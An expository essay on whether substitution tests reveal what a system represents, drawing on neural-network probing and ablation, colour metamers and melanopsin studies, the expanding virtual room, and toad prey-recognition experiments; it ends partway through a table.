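# Whether substitution tests reveal which properties a neural network represents

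## What a substitution test is and what it is supposed to show

A substitution test is an experiment for finding out which properties of the world an animal, person or computer model responds to. The experimenter replaces one property of a scene with another, holds as much else as possible fixed, and checks whether the response changes. Biologists have run such tests on frogs and toads, and psychologists have run them on human volunteers. Machine-learning researchers now run them on artificial neural networks, the kind of program used in modern image recognition.

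A researcher shows a striped circle to a network that sorts pictures into "striped" and "dotted", and the network answers "striped". The researcher then redraws the figure as a square, keeping the same stripes in the same position, and the network gives the same answer with the same confidence. The researcher might conclude that the network cannot tell a circle from a square, and so does not represent shape. The general form of this argument is that if a system responds to P exactly as it responds to Q, it does not represent P.

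One unchanged answer is not enough to support that step. The answer is only one *readout*, meaning the response the experimenter chooses to measure. Other readouts include a verbal report, pupil size, and the output of a decoder attached to the system's internal state. An *undetected substitution* is a swap that leaves the chosen readout unchanged, which can happen for quite different reasons.

### A network with two hidden units

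A neural network is a long calculation in layers. Each layer consists of units, and each unit takes in numbers from the layer before, multiplies them by adjustable weights, adds up the results and passes on a number called its *activation*. In an image model, the bottom layer holds pixel values, the top layer holds a score for each possible answer, and the layers in between are called "hidden". Training adjusts the weights in small steps until the scores are right on a large collection of examples. Nobody decides what the hidden units should respond to, but patterns emerge. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes how early layers may turn into edge detectors while later ones become sensitive to parts of objects.

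Now shrink the striped-or-dotted network to two hidden units, *s* for shape and *t* for texture. Its output is a weighted sum of the two:

output = 0 × *s* + 1 × *t*

The network answers "striped" when the sum is above one half and "dotted" when it is below.

| Picture | *s* | *t* | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Striped circle | 1 | 1 | striped |
| Striped square | 0 | 1 | striped |
| Dotted circle | 1 | 0 | dotted |
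| Dotted square | 0 | 0 | dotted |

Swapping the circle for a square moves the hidden state from (1, 1) to (0, 1). The answer does not change, because the output's weight on *s* is zero. The hidden state therefore differs between circles and squares, but the network's answers do not reveal this.

The difference between P and Q can disappear at three points between the world and the readout, and the toy network has an example of each. In the first, the researcher prints the striped circle on plastic instead of paper, and the camera delivers identical pixels. The swap changes a *distal* property, the philosophers' term for a property of something in the world, but not the *proximal* stimulus, the light or pixels that reach the system. A network that does the same calculation every time must then give the same result, so no readout, however sensitive, could detect the swap.

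Suppose instead that the researcher recolours the stripes from red to blue. The pixels change, but the hidden state stays the same because *s* and *t* respond only to shape and pattern. A later layer that depends only on *s* and *t* therefore cannot recover the colour. Colour metamers are a counterpart in human vision. They are physically different lights that produce the same response in the eye's receptors.

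The swap of circle for square belongs to neither case. The input differs and the hidden state differs, and only the readout stays put.

To detect a difference of that kind, a researcher has to examine the network's internal activations. The usual tool is a *probe*, a simple decoder trained to predict a property from those activations and then tested on new inputs. A probe on the toy network's hidden layer would learn to predict shape from *s* without error.

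Large trained networks behave in much the same way. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained two standard image classifiers, AlexNet and ResNet-50, on synthetic pictures whose shape, texture and colour varied independently. Each network had to sort the pictures by just one of these properties. The researchers then froze the networks and trained linear decoders on their upper layers. The decoders still recovered the properties that were irrelevant to the task at rates above chance, which was one in seven. Unlike *s* in the toy, however, these properties had become harder to decode than in an untrained network of the same design.

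Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, trained a vision transformer to count the black shapes in a picture. This kind of network cuts the image into patches and keeps a list of activations for each. In the final layers, probes on the patches that held an object could recover the total count with over 90% accuracy. Yet when Huang and Chang replaced those activations with ones from a picture with a different count, the network's answer stayed the same. In the middle layers, probes recovered the count poorly, but replacing the activations changed the answer. Brains seem to show a similar split. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, cite work in which researchers could decode an object's category across broad parts of the human visual system, but only some of those signals predicted how people categorised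 the object.

### Absence or error

So far, the problem has been a readout that misses a difference in the state. Another problem arises when the state itself doesn't change. Suppose the toy network has a second output that reads unit *s* and answers "circle" or "square", and that *s* is 1 for both circles and regular polygons with twenty sides. If the researcher swaps a circle for such a polygon, *s* stays at 1 and the answer stays "circle".

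One could say that the network represents "circle or nearly so" rather than circularity, and that this representation was accurate both before and after the swap. One could equally say that the network represents the figure as a circle, and that this representation was inaccurate after the swap. The activations are identical on both accounts, so an undetected swap may mean either that the system does not represent P or that it represents P as present when it is not.

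The choice depends on the notion of *content*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Contents of Perception* distinguishes the contents of a bucket, which are the things inside it, from the contents of a newspaper, which are the information its stories convey. Perceptual content is the second kind. On an influential view, it consists of the conditions under which the experience is accurate. Someone who sees a red fish in a mirror without noticing the mirror has an experience as of a fish in front of them. No fish is there, so the experience is inaccurate, but it still has a definite content. Some philosophers hold instead that experiences have no accuracy conditions and that all error arises later, in judgement. On their view, an undetected swap could never be a mistake of perception itself.

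The philosopher Jerry Fodor showed that a state's causes alone cannot determine what it represents, and Landau and Keren restate the point for machine learning. Suppose a state usually occurs when a dog is in view, but a horse in poor light also triggers it. These causes are consistent with the state representing "dog" and occasionally being wrong, but also with it representing "dog or horse in poor light" and never being wrong. Fodor called this the disjunction problem.

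*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) works through the problem for a small network that judges whether two items are the same. On almost every pair, the network follows a simple rule, with one internal state for "same" and another for "different". But one pair of different items puts it into the "same" state, and it gives the wrong label. Under the simple rule, the network has misrepresented that pair. A more complicated rule that includes the exception would fit the network perfectly, but under that rule the network makes no error. To say that the network made an error, one has to prefer the simpler rule even though it fits slightly worse.

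There can be good reasons for that preference: the simpler description may predict the network's behaviour better elsewhere, or a larger system may treat the wrong label as a fault and correct it. The same applies to the polygon. If the engineers trained the second output on examples that marked twenty-sided polygons as "not a circle", then "mistaken" is the natural description. This is much less clear if no such polygon appeared in training. Either way, the answer depends on how the network was trained and is used, so running the swap again would not help.

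### Why one failed pair proves little

Even where the dilemma does not bite, a single pair of pictures is weak evidence of absence, and a small calculation shows how weak. Suppose P holds in half of all images. A unit R switches on when P holds and off when it does not, but errs one time in ten in each direction. Information theory measures uncertainty by *entropy*, H, in bits, where one fair coin toss is worth one bit. The *mutual information* between P and R is the amount by which the value of R reduces uncertainty about P:

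I(P; R) = H(P) − H(P | R)

Before anyone looks at R, the uncertainty about P is 1 bit. Once R is known, what remains is the uncertainty of a guess that is right nine times in ten:

H(P | R) = −0.9 log₂ 0.9 − 0.1 log₂ 0.1 ≈ 0.47 bits

So R carries about 0.53 bits about P, more than half of all there is to know.

Pairs that fool the unit are nevertheless easy to come by. Draw one image with P and one without, at random. The unit is on for both with probability 0.9 × 0.1, and off for both with the same probability, so 18% of such pairs leave it unchanged. In a collection of a million images that comes to some 45 billion pairs. A researcher who goes looking for an undetected swap will find one, and may then be tempted to announce that the unit is blind to P. If the researcher draws the pairs at random, on the other hand, repetition soon begins to count. Ten undetected swaps in a row would happen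 to this unit about once in 28 million attempts, provided its errors are independent. (In carefully matched pairs they may not be, since an odd background can hold the unit at "on" for both pictures.)

If, however, exchanging P for Q never changes the state in any image across the whole population of inputs, the state does not depend on P once everything else is fixed. The state then carries no information about P as long as P varies independently of everything else in the images, but often it does not. Suppose circles and squares are equally common, but nine circles in ten are striped and nine squares in ten are dotted. Unit *t* responds only to texture, so changing the shape never changes its state. Yet *t* agrees with the shape in nine pictures out of ten, so it carries 0.53 bits about shape, exactly as much as the unit that does detect its property but sometimes errs. The best argument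 for running substitution tests is that systematic swapping can distinguish these two units, while mutual information cannot.

### Information, usability and use

Some disputes about undetected swaps are about what "represents" means. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026), a collaboration between philosophers, neuroscientists and computer scientists, sorts the word's meanings into three levels without ranking them. Each level suits a different kind of research.

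At the level of information, an internal state represents any property it statistically depends on. This is the ordinary sense in machine learning, where any hidden activation counts as a representation of the input. Under this definition, a representation cannot be wrong. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image, who reaches left for an object on the right. This person's visual system carries as much information about the scene as anyone else's, so measuring information gives no reason to say that it misrepresents where the object is.

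At the level of usability, the information should also bear on the system's goals, or come in a format that later stages could use, or both. Signals leaving the retina contain information about which object is in view, but it is too tangled for a linear decoder to extract. A rat in a maze may carry easily readable information about the texture of the walls that has no bearing on finding food. Responses can be wrong at this level because a goal provides a standard for judging them. Baker and colleagues suppose, for argument, that a face-selective area of the brain responds identically to faces and to electrical sockets that look like faces. Considered only as information, its activity stands for "face or face-like socket". If the task is to identify other people, the response to the socket is a mistake. But the researcher has chosen the task, and this level provides no way to settle a disagreement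 about which task is the right one.

At the level of use, a state represents a property only if the state causally affects behaviour or other downstream parts of the system.

Unit *s* in the original one-output network carries information about shape, a full bit if circles and squares are equally common. The information is in the most readable format possible, so it also counts as usable, at least if we can name a goal for which shape matters. It is not in use, because nothing reads it. Whether the network represents shape therefore depends on which sense of "represent" we mean.

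Claims at different levels also need different measurements. An unchanged internal state is evidence about what information the system carries, while unchanged behaviour is at best evidence about what information it uses. For example, frogs snap at cardboard cut-outs of worms, and from this Baker and colleagues infer only that frogs hunt using features that cut-outs and worms share. They add that the inference fails if unnatural objects trigger different mechanisms.

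### Harding's criteria

To establish use, somebody has to interfere with the state. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, sets out how to do this for language models, and the method carries over to images. A pattern of activations represents a property, on this proposal, if it meets three criteria:

- **Information:** the pattern carries information about the property.
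- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** it is possible, at least in principle, for an activation to misrepresent the property on some input.

Harding calls these building blocks for a theory and does not claim that they are necessary and sufficient. Each comes with a test.

To test whether a network's activations carry information about a property, researchers can train a probe to predict the property from those activations. The probe's error puts an upper limit on how much uncertainty about the property remains once the activations are known, so a successful probe establishes a minimum amount of mutual information between the two. A failed probe doesn't show that the information is absent, since the probe may have been too simple or badly trained.

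To test whether the system uses the information, the researcher *ablates* the property, altering the activations so that every plausible probe becomes less certain about it while probes for other properties perform roughly as before. If the system used the information, its output should get worse in a way that reflects the loss. For example, suppose a language model continuing "the man with the children" gives 99% to "is" and 1% to "are". Without the information about singular and plural, it should move towards 50% for each. If it switched to 99% "was" instead, the ablation must have disturbed something else.

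To test for misrepresentation, the researcher corrects the activations by pushing them towards the true value of the property. If the output improves accordingly, the original activation misrepresented the input.

By these tests, the toy network represents texture but not shape for the task of sorting by texture. A probe reads shape from *s* perfectly, so *s* meets the information criterion. It fails the use criterion because ablating it, by fixing its value at one half for every picture, changes no answer. It also cannot misrepresent in Harding's sense, because even if a fault made *s* read 0 for a circle, correcting the fault would not improve the network's answers. Unit *t* does represent texture. Fixing *t* at one half leaves the network unable to decide. Forcing it to 0 on a striped figure makes the network answer "dotted", and correcting the value restores the right answer.

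In this network, the ablation and the original swap both leave the answer unchanged, but the two tests can disagree. A second network could replace *t* with a unit *u* that is on when exactly one of "circle" and "striped" is true. Its output compares *u* with *s* and answers "striped" when they differ, which is correct for all four pictures. Swapping circle for square still never changes the answer, but ablating *s* reduces the network to guessing, because *u* alone carries no information about texture. The network uses *s* on every picture to cancel the effect of shape on *u*. So if swapping a property never changes the answer, even across every possible pair, the system may still use that property.

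Harding's framework also helps distinguish absence from misrepresentation. On this framework, information belongs to the whole pattern of activations across a task's inputs, and a single activation carries information only relative to some way of decoding that pattern. A property is absent when the pattern carries no information about it. Misrepresentation happens when the pattern does carry that information, but a particular activation leads later layers to treat the input as having a property it lacks. A single undetected pair involves only two activations, so it cannot establish absence.

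### Yetman's objection

The third criterion, misrepresentation, is the contested one. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, instead proposes four conditions that leave it out: an internal state carries information about a feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal part in the mechanism behind that behaviour. The usual reason for including misrepresentation is that correct representation explains success and misrepresentation explains failure. Yetman replies that a representation by itself explains neither, because the outcome depends on how the system uses it. Someone who always holds a good map of Toronto upside down will reliably get lost, while a map that is wrong about every street except the highways is good enough for a person who drives only on highways.

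Yetman's highway map is a good objection to inferring errors directly from behaviour, but a less convincing reason to do without misrepresentation. It supports his point only because most of the map is wrong, and a map that can be wrong can misrepresent. The example does weaken Harding's test. Correcting the side streets would not improve the highway driver's journey, so the test would not detect those errors. Harding partly allows for this, granting that an incorrect representation typically, though not always, makes performance worse.

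Other researchers are divided on the misrepresentation criterion. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, adopt all three of Harding's criteria, while *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024) treats misrepresentation as redundant for its own purposes. The idea of misrepresentation is hard to give up for substitution tests, because without it every undetected swap would have to mean that the network doesn't represent the property.

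Yetman's conditions support a more cautious conclusion about the original toy network than Harding's tests do. Unit *s* carries information about shape, but it does not meet the conditions because the network shows no shape-related behaviour for it to enable. However, Yetman offers the conditions as jointly sufficient and stays neutral on whether they are necessary, so a state that fails them may still be a representation.

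## Human vision: matched lights, and a room that grows unnoticed

In colour vision, scientists can explain an undetected substitution by how the eye's receptors work. A television screen shows a lemon by mixing red and green light. The light from a real lemon has quite a different composition, but viewers may see the same yellow. When they do, the two lights are called metamers.

### One number per receptor

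The retina, the light-sensitive layer at the back of the eye, has three types of receptor for daylight and colour vision, called cones. They respond best to wavelengths of about 420, 530 and 558 nanometres, but each responds to a broad range around its peak. A cone's output is a single number that depends on how much light it absorbs, not on the wavelength of that light. Vision scientists call this the *principle of univariance*.

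*The Method of Silent Substitution for Examining Melanopsin Contributions to Pupil Control* (Spitschan and Woelders, 2018) uses three lights to show why a single type of receptor is colour-blind. Suppose a receptor is fully sensitive at its peak wavelength and half as sensitive at two others, one on either side. Then 50 units of light at the peak produce a response of 50, and so do 100 units at either of the other wavelengths, so the light cannot be identified from the response.

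When the light is a mixture, the receptor adds up the contributions. Write E(λ) for the amount of light at wavelength λ and F(λ) for the receptor's sensitivity there:

excitation = sum over all λ of F(λ) × E(λ)

An eye with three types of cone reduces every spectrum to three such sums. If we describe a spectrum by the amount of light at every tenth nanometre from 400 to 700, we need 31 numbers, and the cones keep three. That leaves 28 independent ways to alter the spectrum without affecting any cone, so long as no amount of light falls below zero. Each such alteration produces a metamer of the original light. (Researchers also construct metamers for artificial networks, by optimising an image.)

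### Silent substitution

Besides cones, the retina has rods, which work in dim light, and a small group of nerve cells that contain their own light-sensitive pigment, *melanopsin*. Melanopsin responds best at about 480 nanometres, and the cells containing it signal the general light level to several parts of the brain, including the internal clock. No single wavelength excites melanopsin alone, because the sensitivities of the receptors overlap. Experimenters therefore use *silent substitution*, in which they replace one light with a metamer that excites the cones equally but excites a chosen receptor more or less.

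Turning a lamp up or down scales its whole spectrum, so each receptor's excitation is a weighted sum of the lamp settings and can be calculated with linear algebra. The example here is an imaginary eye with two types of cone and a third receptor, lit by three lamps. The numbers under each lamp show how much one unit of its light excites each receptor.

| Receptor | Lamp 1 | Lamp 2 | Lamp 3 | Effect of changing the lamps by (1, 1, −3) |
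|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cone 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 + 1 − 3 = 0 |
| Cone 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 + 2 − 3 = 0 |
| Third receptor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 + 1 − 6 = −4 |

To find this change, call the three adjustments x, y and z. Both cones must stay as they were:

2x + y + z = 0

x + 2y + z = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives x = y, and then z = −3x. Every silent change is therefore a multiple of (1, 1, −3). If all three lamps start at 4, adding (1, 1, −3) changes their settings to 5, 5 and 1. All three receptors start with an excitation of 16. The cones stay at 16, while the third receptor drops to 12, a *contrast* of −25%.

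With only the first two lamps, the equations would be 2x + y = 0 and x + 2y = 0, and the only solution is to leave both lamps unchanged. An experimenter needs at least as many lamps as there are receptor types to control. The human eye requires five, because it has three types of cone, rods, and cells containing melanopsin. Four are sufficient if the light is bright enough to saturate the rods.

The weak point is the table's rows, which for real eyes come from a standard observer, and individuals differ from it. *ISCEV extended protocol for the photoreceptor directed ERG* (Kremers, Barboni and colleagues, 2026), a guide for eye clinics, lists variation in the genes for the cone pigments and in how much light the lens and other parts of the eye transmit. Suppose one person's first cone has the row (2, 1, 1.1). The same change of lamps lowers its excitation by 0.3, a contrast of nearly −2%.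 The substitution is then no longer completely silent, and a response to it might come from that cone.

### What equal sensations prove

To conclude that a person will report no difference between two lights because their receptors absorb both equally, researchers need a principle that connects physiology with experience. The physiologist Giles Brindley proposed one and called it a *linking hypothesis*. Under this hypothesis, if two stimuli cause physically indistinguishable signals to travel from the sense organs to the brain, the sensations the subject reports, in words, symbols or actions, must also be indistinguishable.

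The vision scientist Davida Teller examined such principles in a 1984 article, "Linking propositions", which Noe and Thompson (2002) reprinted in their anthology *Vision and Mind*. Four of her propositions concern identity:

| Proposition | Claim | Does it follow from Brindley's hypothesis? |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | Same neural state, so same sensation | It is the hypothesis |
| Contrapositive | Different sensations, so different neural states | Yes |
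| Converse | Same sensation, so same neural state | No |
| Contrapositive of the converse | Different neural states, so different sensations | No |

Teller's list also includes looser propositions, for example that similar neural states go with similar sensations.

Inferring from an undetected swap that a property is not represented assumes that equal sensations imply equal brain states. Morgan, Melmoth and Solomon (2013), in *Linking hypotheses underlying Class A and Class B methods*, explain why this assumption is unjustified. Some people lose colour vision through brain damage although their cones still work. Red and green lights still excite those cones differently, but the sensations no longer differ in colour. Morgan and colleagues conclude that we cannot directly infer anything about brain states from equal sensations. It is safer to infer that if someone can tell two stimuli apart,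 at least one neuron must respond to them differently.

Equal sensations might still imply equal activity at some particular stage of the brain. Teller and Edward Pugh called the set of neurons whose activity is the immediate basis of perception the *bridge locus*, and added that most vision scientists would agree it is not in the retina. Kozuch and Kok (2026), in *Methodological foundations for locating the neural correlates of low-level visual experience*, look for it using a stricter principle, that a neural system can underlie an experience only if the two match in content. They cite experiments that showed a different picture to each eye, so that experience alternated between the pictures. Activity stayed stable in about 80% of the neurons in the first visual area of the cortex, but alternated in about 90% of those in a later area, the inferotemporal cortex. A difference in experience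 can therefore go with little change in activity at one stage and a large change at another.

The premise of "equal sensations" also needs a test. Brindley separated *Class A* observations, which establish whether people can discriminate two stimuli, from *Class B* observations, which concern how stimuli look. For example, people can detect a misalignment of about five seconds of arc between two lines, which is a Class A observation. Two aligned patches look misaligned when the stripes inside them drift in opposite directions, which is a Class B observation, as are all illusions. Morgan and colleagues pass on a rule of thumb called the pigeon test, under which a task is Class A if a pigeon could be trained to do it with rewards.

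To establish that two lights are indistinguishable, an experimenter must therefore use a *forced-choice* test, in which the subject sees both lights and has to say which is which on every trial, guessing when unsure. In practice, the lights count as indistinguishable if the subject does not do significantly better than chance.

Those two standards can lead to different verdicts when a test has too few trials. With two options and 100 trials, a subject needs 59 correct answers to beat chance at the usual 5% level. Someone who can tell the lights apart, but is right only 55% of the time, will fall short in about three such tests out of four, and the lights will be wrongly judged indistinguishable. With 1,000 trials, the same person would beat chance more than nine times in ten.

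Forced choice alone does not make a question about appearance Class A. Suppose subjects judge whether a dot, shown at many positions, lies above or below a line. A graph of their answers has a slope, which reflects how finely they discriminate, and a midpoint, the position at which they answer "above" half the time. When Morgan and colleagues asked people to answer "up" whenever they were unsure, the midpoint moved but the slope stayed the same. A shifted midpoint may therefore reflect a change in what people see or only in how they guess. This ambiguity applies to the brightness and size judgements below, which are both midpoints.

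### One swap, several readouts

Brown, Tsujimura and colleagues (2012), in *Melanopsin-Based Brightness Discrimination in Mice and Humans*, used four lamps to make metamers, lights that excited all three cones equally, whose melanopsin excitation ranged from 11% below a reference light to 11% above it. None of six subjects detected a difference in colour. The subjects then judged whether each metamer was brighter than a test light of adjustable intensity. For all six, the test light had to be more intense to match the metamer with more melanopsin excitation, and less intense to match the one with less. The metamers therefore matched in colour but not in brightness. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that the subjects may not have perceived the melanopsin signal as such, since a visual quality that people cannot perceive can still bias their judgements.

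Schöllhorn, Stefani and colleagues (2023), in *Melanopic irradiance defines the impact of evening display light on sleep latency*, tested a much larger difference in melanopsin excitation over a whole evening. They built a display with five primary colours instead of the usual three, which let them change melanopsin excitation while holding cone excitation constant. The high-melanopsin setting excited melanopsin 200–300% more than the low one.

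Seventy-two healthy men aged 18 to 35 took part, 18 at each of four luminance levels. The levels ranged from dim light to the brightness of a computer screen. Each man spent one evening with the low setting and another with the high setting, in balanced order. He sat 60 centimetres from the screen for three and a half hours, starting four hours before his usual bedtime. The researchers measured in his saliva the level of melatonin, a hormone that rises in the evening, and asked him every half hour how sleepy he felt. They then recorded his sleep for eight hours and took more saliva in the morning.

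The table shows the effect of the low-melanopsin screen compared with the high one. A dash means no significant difference.

| Readout | Level 1 (27 cd/m²) | Level 2 | Level 3 (134 cd/m²) | Level 4 (284 cd/m²) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Melatonin concentration during exposure | higher | higher | higher | higher |
| Total melatonin during exposure | higher | – | higher | higher |
| Start of the evening rise in melatonin | earlier | – | earlier | earlier |
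| Melatonin the next morning | lower | – | – | lower |
| Time taken to fall asleep | – | – | – (p = 0.057) | shorter |
| Self-rated sleepiness | higher | higher | higher | higher |

Where the evening rise came earlier, it was by about half an hour. The effects on melatonin concentration during exposure were small at every level.

Most of the dashes are weak evidence of no effect. Three measures of melatonin show no effect at level 2, though two of them show one at the dimmer level 1 and the brighter level 3. This pattern is inconsistent with a real threshold and could easily be due to chance in a group of at most 18 men. For falling asleep, the difference is significant only on the brightest screen and borderline on the next brightest. This more orderly pattern suggests that it takes more light to affect falling asleep.

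Schöllhorn and colleagues also plotted the averages from all eight conditions against melanopsin excitation, expressed as the amount of daylight with the same effect on the pigment. From the lowest condition (about 5 lux) to the highest (about 150), the average time to fall asleep rose by about half, total melatonin fell by about half, and the evening rise in melatonin came about an hour later. Ordinary illuminance, which does not account for melanopsin, predicted none of these three measures. Sleepiness ratings did not follow the dose on either scale, even though the low setting made men feel sleepier at every level.

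A colour judgement would presumably have missed this swap, but saliva samples revealed it. This resembles the toy network whose shape unit had no effect on its answers about texture, except that here the corresponding signal affects other parts of the system. Sleepiness ratings also differed between the screens, so the swap affected what people reported as well as their bodies, even though nobody was rating the light.

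Schöllhorn and colleagues describe their screens as visually indistinguishable, but they infer this from the match in cone excitation. By the standard of Morgan and colleagues, showing it would require a forced-choice test. Brown and colleagues found shifts in brightness with differences of only 11% in either direction, so a viewer seeing the two screens side by side might well have picked out the brighter one. It is safer to say only that the screens matched in cone excitation.

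Spitschan, Gardasevic and colleagues (2019), in *Pupil responses to hidden photoreceptor–specific modulations in movies*, measured a faster response. Eleven people, including two of the researchers, watched a greyscale *Tom and Jerry* cartoon in four versions. In three of them, the researchers added a slow wave to the picture, with one cycle every four seconds and a contrast of 28%. The wave affected only the cones in one version, only melanopsin in another, and both in the third. The fourth version had no wave.

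The pupils followed the combined wave with an amplitude of 5.1% of their average size and the cone wave with 4.1%. The melanopsin wave produced 2.1%, compared with 1.1% at the same frequency in the version without a wave (p = 0.018). This effect was small and varied a good deal between viewers. The researchers adjusted the lights for age group but did not calibrate them for each person, so some of the response might come from cones that the wave failed to silence. They also report no test of whether viewers could see the waves, so "hidden" describes how they built the film, and showing that the audience noticed nothing would take another experiment.

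### A room that grows with each step

In the melanopsin studies, the colour readout doesn't reflect a difference because the cones don't register it. *Humans ignore motion and stereo cues* (Glennerster, Tcheang and colleagues, 2006) reports that people can also miss a difference that reaches their eyes at full strength. Participants wore a virtual-reality headset and walked across a brick-walled room, which grew to four times its size in every direction as they walked. None of them noticed, though some felt that the length of their strides was changing.

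The computer enlarged the room around a point midway between the participant's eyes, so that each brick grew and receded in proportion. Its direction and apparent width from that point stayed the same, so the participant could detect the change only by comparing views from different positions. For eyes 6.5 centimetres apart, the directions to a brick differ by about 1.9 degrees when it is two metres away and by about 0.5 degrees once it has receded to eight metres. This difference is the *stereo* cue to distance. Walking gives a similar cue, *motion parallax*, because a step sideways shifts the view of a near brick more than that of a far one.

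The stereo and motion cues both changed fourfold, while the smallest change in stereo depth that people can detect is 10–20%, a comparison made in *Stereo and Motion Parallax Cues in Human 3D Vision* (Rauschecker, Solomon and Glennerster, 2006). In the same apparatus, people could tell from stereo and motion alone that they had walked through a virtual wall from a small room into a larger one. Weak signals therefore cannot explain why people missed the expansion.

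The experimenters also tested judgements of size. A participant saw a cube on the left, where the room was small, then walked to the right, where the first cube had vanished and a second one appeared in the enlarged room, and said which cube was larger. The researchers used many such answers to work out what size the second cube had to be to look the same as the first. *View-Based Approaches to Spatial Representation in Human Vision* (Glennerster, Hansard and Fitzgibbon, 2009) reports data from five participants, whose errors depended on viewing distance. At six metres, they matched the first cube with one almost four times as large. At 1.5 metres, their matches were closer to the first cube's true size.

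A weighted average of two size estimates fits these results fairly well. One estimate comes from stereo and motion, and the other comes from texture and assumes the bricks have not changed size. Suppose both give 10 centimetres for a 10-centimetre cube in the small room. In the large room the bricks are four times as big, so the same cube spans a quarter as many of them, and the texture estimate falls to 2.5 centimetres while the other stays at 10. With equal weights the average is 6.25 centimetres, so the cube looks too small. A cube in the large room would have to measure 16 centimetres to look the same size as the 10-centimetre cube in the small room. It would have to measure 40 centimetres if texture had all the weight, and 10 if stereo and motion did.

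Rauschecker and colleagues estimated these weights from their size-matching data. Texture had a weight of 0.43 for cubes at 0.75 metres and 0.56 at 1.5 metres. The increase makes sense because stereo and motion become less reliable with distance.

Rauschecker and colleagues then tried to train five people, two of them authors, to rely on one kind of cue. A run of 800 trials took three to four hours and nearly five kilometres of walking. When the feedback rewarded matches based on the bricks, participants' average deviation from those matches fell by a factor of 3.9. When it rewarded matches based on true physical size, the average deviation fell by a factor of 4.1. Oddly, though, participants became worse in a room that stayed the same size if the two cubes stood at different distances. Rauschecker and colleagues conclude that people have no direct access to the stereo and motion cues, which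 affect perceived size only after the visual system has combined them with texture.

The training with feedback also helps show how completely people missed the expansion. Participants' reports that they noticed nothing are weaker evidence than chance performance in a forced-choice test would be. But anyone who could tell the expanding trials from the shrinking ones could have used that difference to answer correctly more often. Participants seem instead to have adjusted their answers according to how far away the cubes looked, which helped on some trials and hurt on others. All of them still said that the room had stayed the same size.

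People's failure to notice the room growing may be partly specific to this set-up. *Humans ignore motion and stereo cues* attributes the failure to an assumption that the world is stable. *Does vision extract absolute distance from vergence?* adds that when a stimulus fills the whole field of view, people do not see it move in depth, even if their eyes must turn rapidly inwards or outwards to follow it. People used the same cues successfully when walking through the virtual wall gave them a reason to expect a different room, which fits the stability explanation better.

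### Is size unrepresented or misrepresented?

The brain does represent some information about the room's true scale. If it had none, the cube matches at 1.5 metres would be as far off as those at six. This information affects what people do, but not their report that the room is stable.

Calling that report a misrepresentation requires evidence that participants took the room to stay the same size, beyond their failure to register the change. Someone who forgets to look at the clock does not thereby represent the time as standing still. In the matches at six metres, people chose cubes almost four times too large, as they would if they took the bricks to have kept their size. That assumption, which is false in this room, therefore affected their matches. The strides also support this interpretation, because participants who felt their steps change length had registered a discrepancy and attributed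 it to their own bodies. Colour metamers involve no comparable error, since the experience of two lights as equally yellow need not imply that their spectra are the same.

It is hard to say what false size the brain assigns to the room. *A Demonstration of ‘Broken’ Visual Space* (Svarverud, Gilson and Glennerster, 2012) tested whether any single size could explain people's judgements. Participants compared the distances of squares that appeared one after another. On half the trials, the room changed size fourfold between squares, again without their noticing. The study used two methods to estimate the distance at which a square D in the large room would match a square A in the small room. One matched A to an intermediate square B, out in the open, across the expansion, and then matched B to D within the large room. The other matched A to a square C near the wall within the small room, and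 then matched C to D across the expansion.

In all 13 comparisons, from five participants at two distances and three at a third, the route past the wall put D farther away than the other route did. A single map of the room, even a distorted one, would put D in the same place by both routes, so no consistent three-dimensional layout fits these judgements. Participants relied more on the room's texture when a square was close to the wall, so the error depended on which squares they were comparing.

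In their 2009 paper, Glennerster and colleagues suggest that the brain may store views of a scene, together with the movements that lead from one view to the next, instead of building such a map. In the expanding room, a walker receives the expected views in the expected order, but at an unusual rate. On this account, the walker recognises a familiar sequence and has no estimate of the room's size that could be wrong. They acknowledge that the proposal is only a sketch, but it fits the conflicting distance matches better than a single distorted map does.

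"Misrepresented" is therefore the better description of the cubes, whose apparent size is wrong by an amount that experimenters can measure and largely predict. The word also fits the belief that the room has stayed the same. This does not show that the brain holds a wrong value for the room's size, and the distance matches are good evidence that its judgements do not all share a single value.

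## The toad that snaps at cardboard

In the expanding room, the experimenters asked people which cube was larger, and that question determined which answers were wrong. We can't ask a toad what it sees. A hungry common toad will turn towards a strip of cardboard and snap at it if the strip moves in the right way. Philosophers have argued for decades over whether this is a mistake, because the answer depends on what the toad's brain represents, and the behaviour is consistent with several possibilities.

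### Worms and anti-worms

In the early 1960s, the German neuroethologist Jörg-Peter Ewert began studying how toads recognise prey. (Neuroethologists study the nerve cells behind natural behaviour.) In his standard experiment, a black shape circles the toad at constant speed against a white background. The toad turns to follow shapes that interest it, and the experimenters count its turns per minute.

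Ewert, Borchers and Wietersheim (1978), in *Question of Prey Feature Detectors in the Toad's Bufo bufo (L.) Visual System*, analysed data from 20 toads. The starting shape was a square with sides of 2.5 millimetres, seven centimetres from the toad's eye. The experimenters made it two, four, eight or ten times as long, either along its direction of movement (a "worm") or across it (an "anti-worm"). The longest worm and the longest anti-worm were therefore the same 25 by 2.5 millimetre strip, turned through a right angle. Swapping one for the other does not change the area, colour or speed.

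Toads reacted strongly to this swap. Within limits, a longer worm drew more turns, while a longer anti-worm drew fewer. Ewert and colleagues measured the preference with the formula

D = (R_worm − R_anti-worm) / (R_worm + R_anti-worm)

where R is the rate of response. A toad that turned 30 times a minute for the worm and 10 times for the anti-worm would score 20/40, or 0.5. A score of 1 would mean that it responded only to the worm. What matters is how the strip lies relative to its own movement, so a horizontal strip becomes an anti-worm when it moves vertically.

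The researchers then looked for nerve cells that responded in the same way. They showed the shapes to paralysed toads, recorded how fast single cells fired, and correlated each cell type's firing rates with the turning rates of the freely moving toads.

| Type of cell | Location | Correlation with turning, worms | Correlation with turning, anti-worms |
|---|---|---|---|
| R2 | retina | 0.9 | 0.8 |
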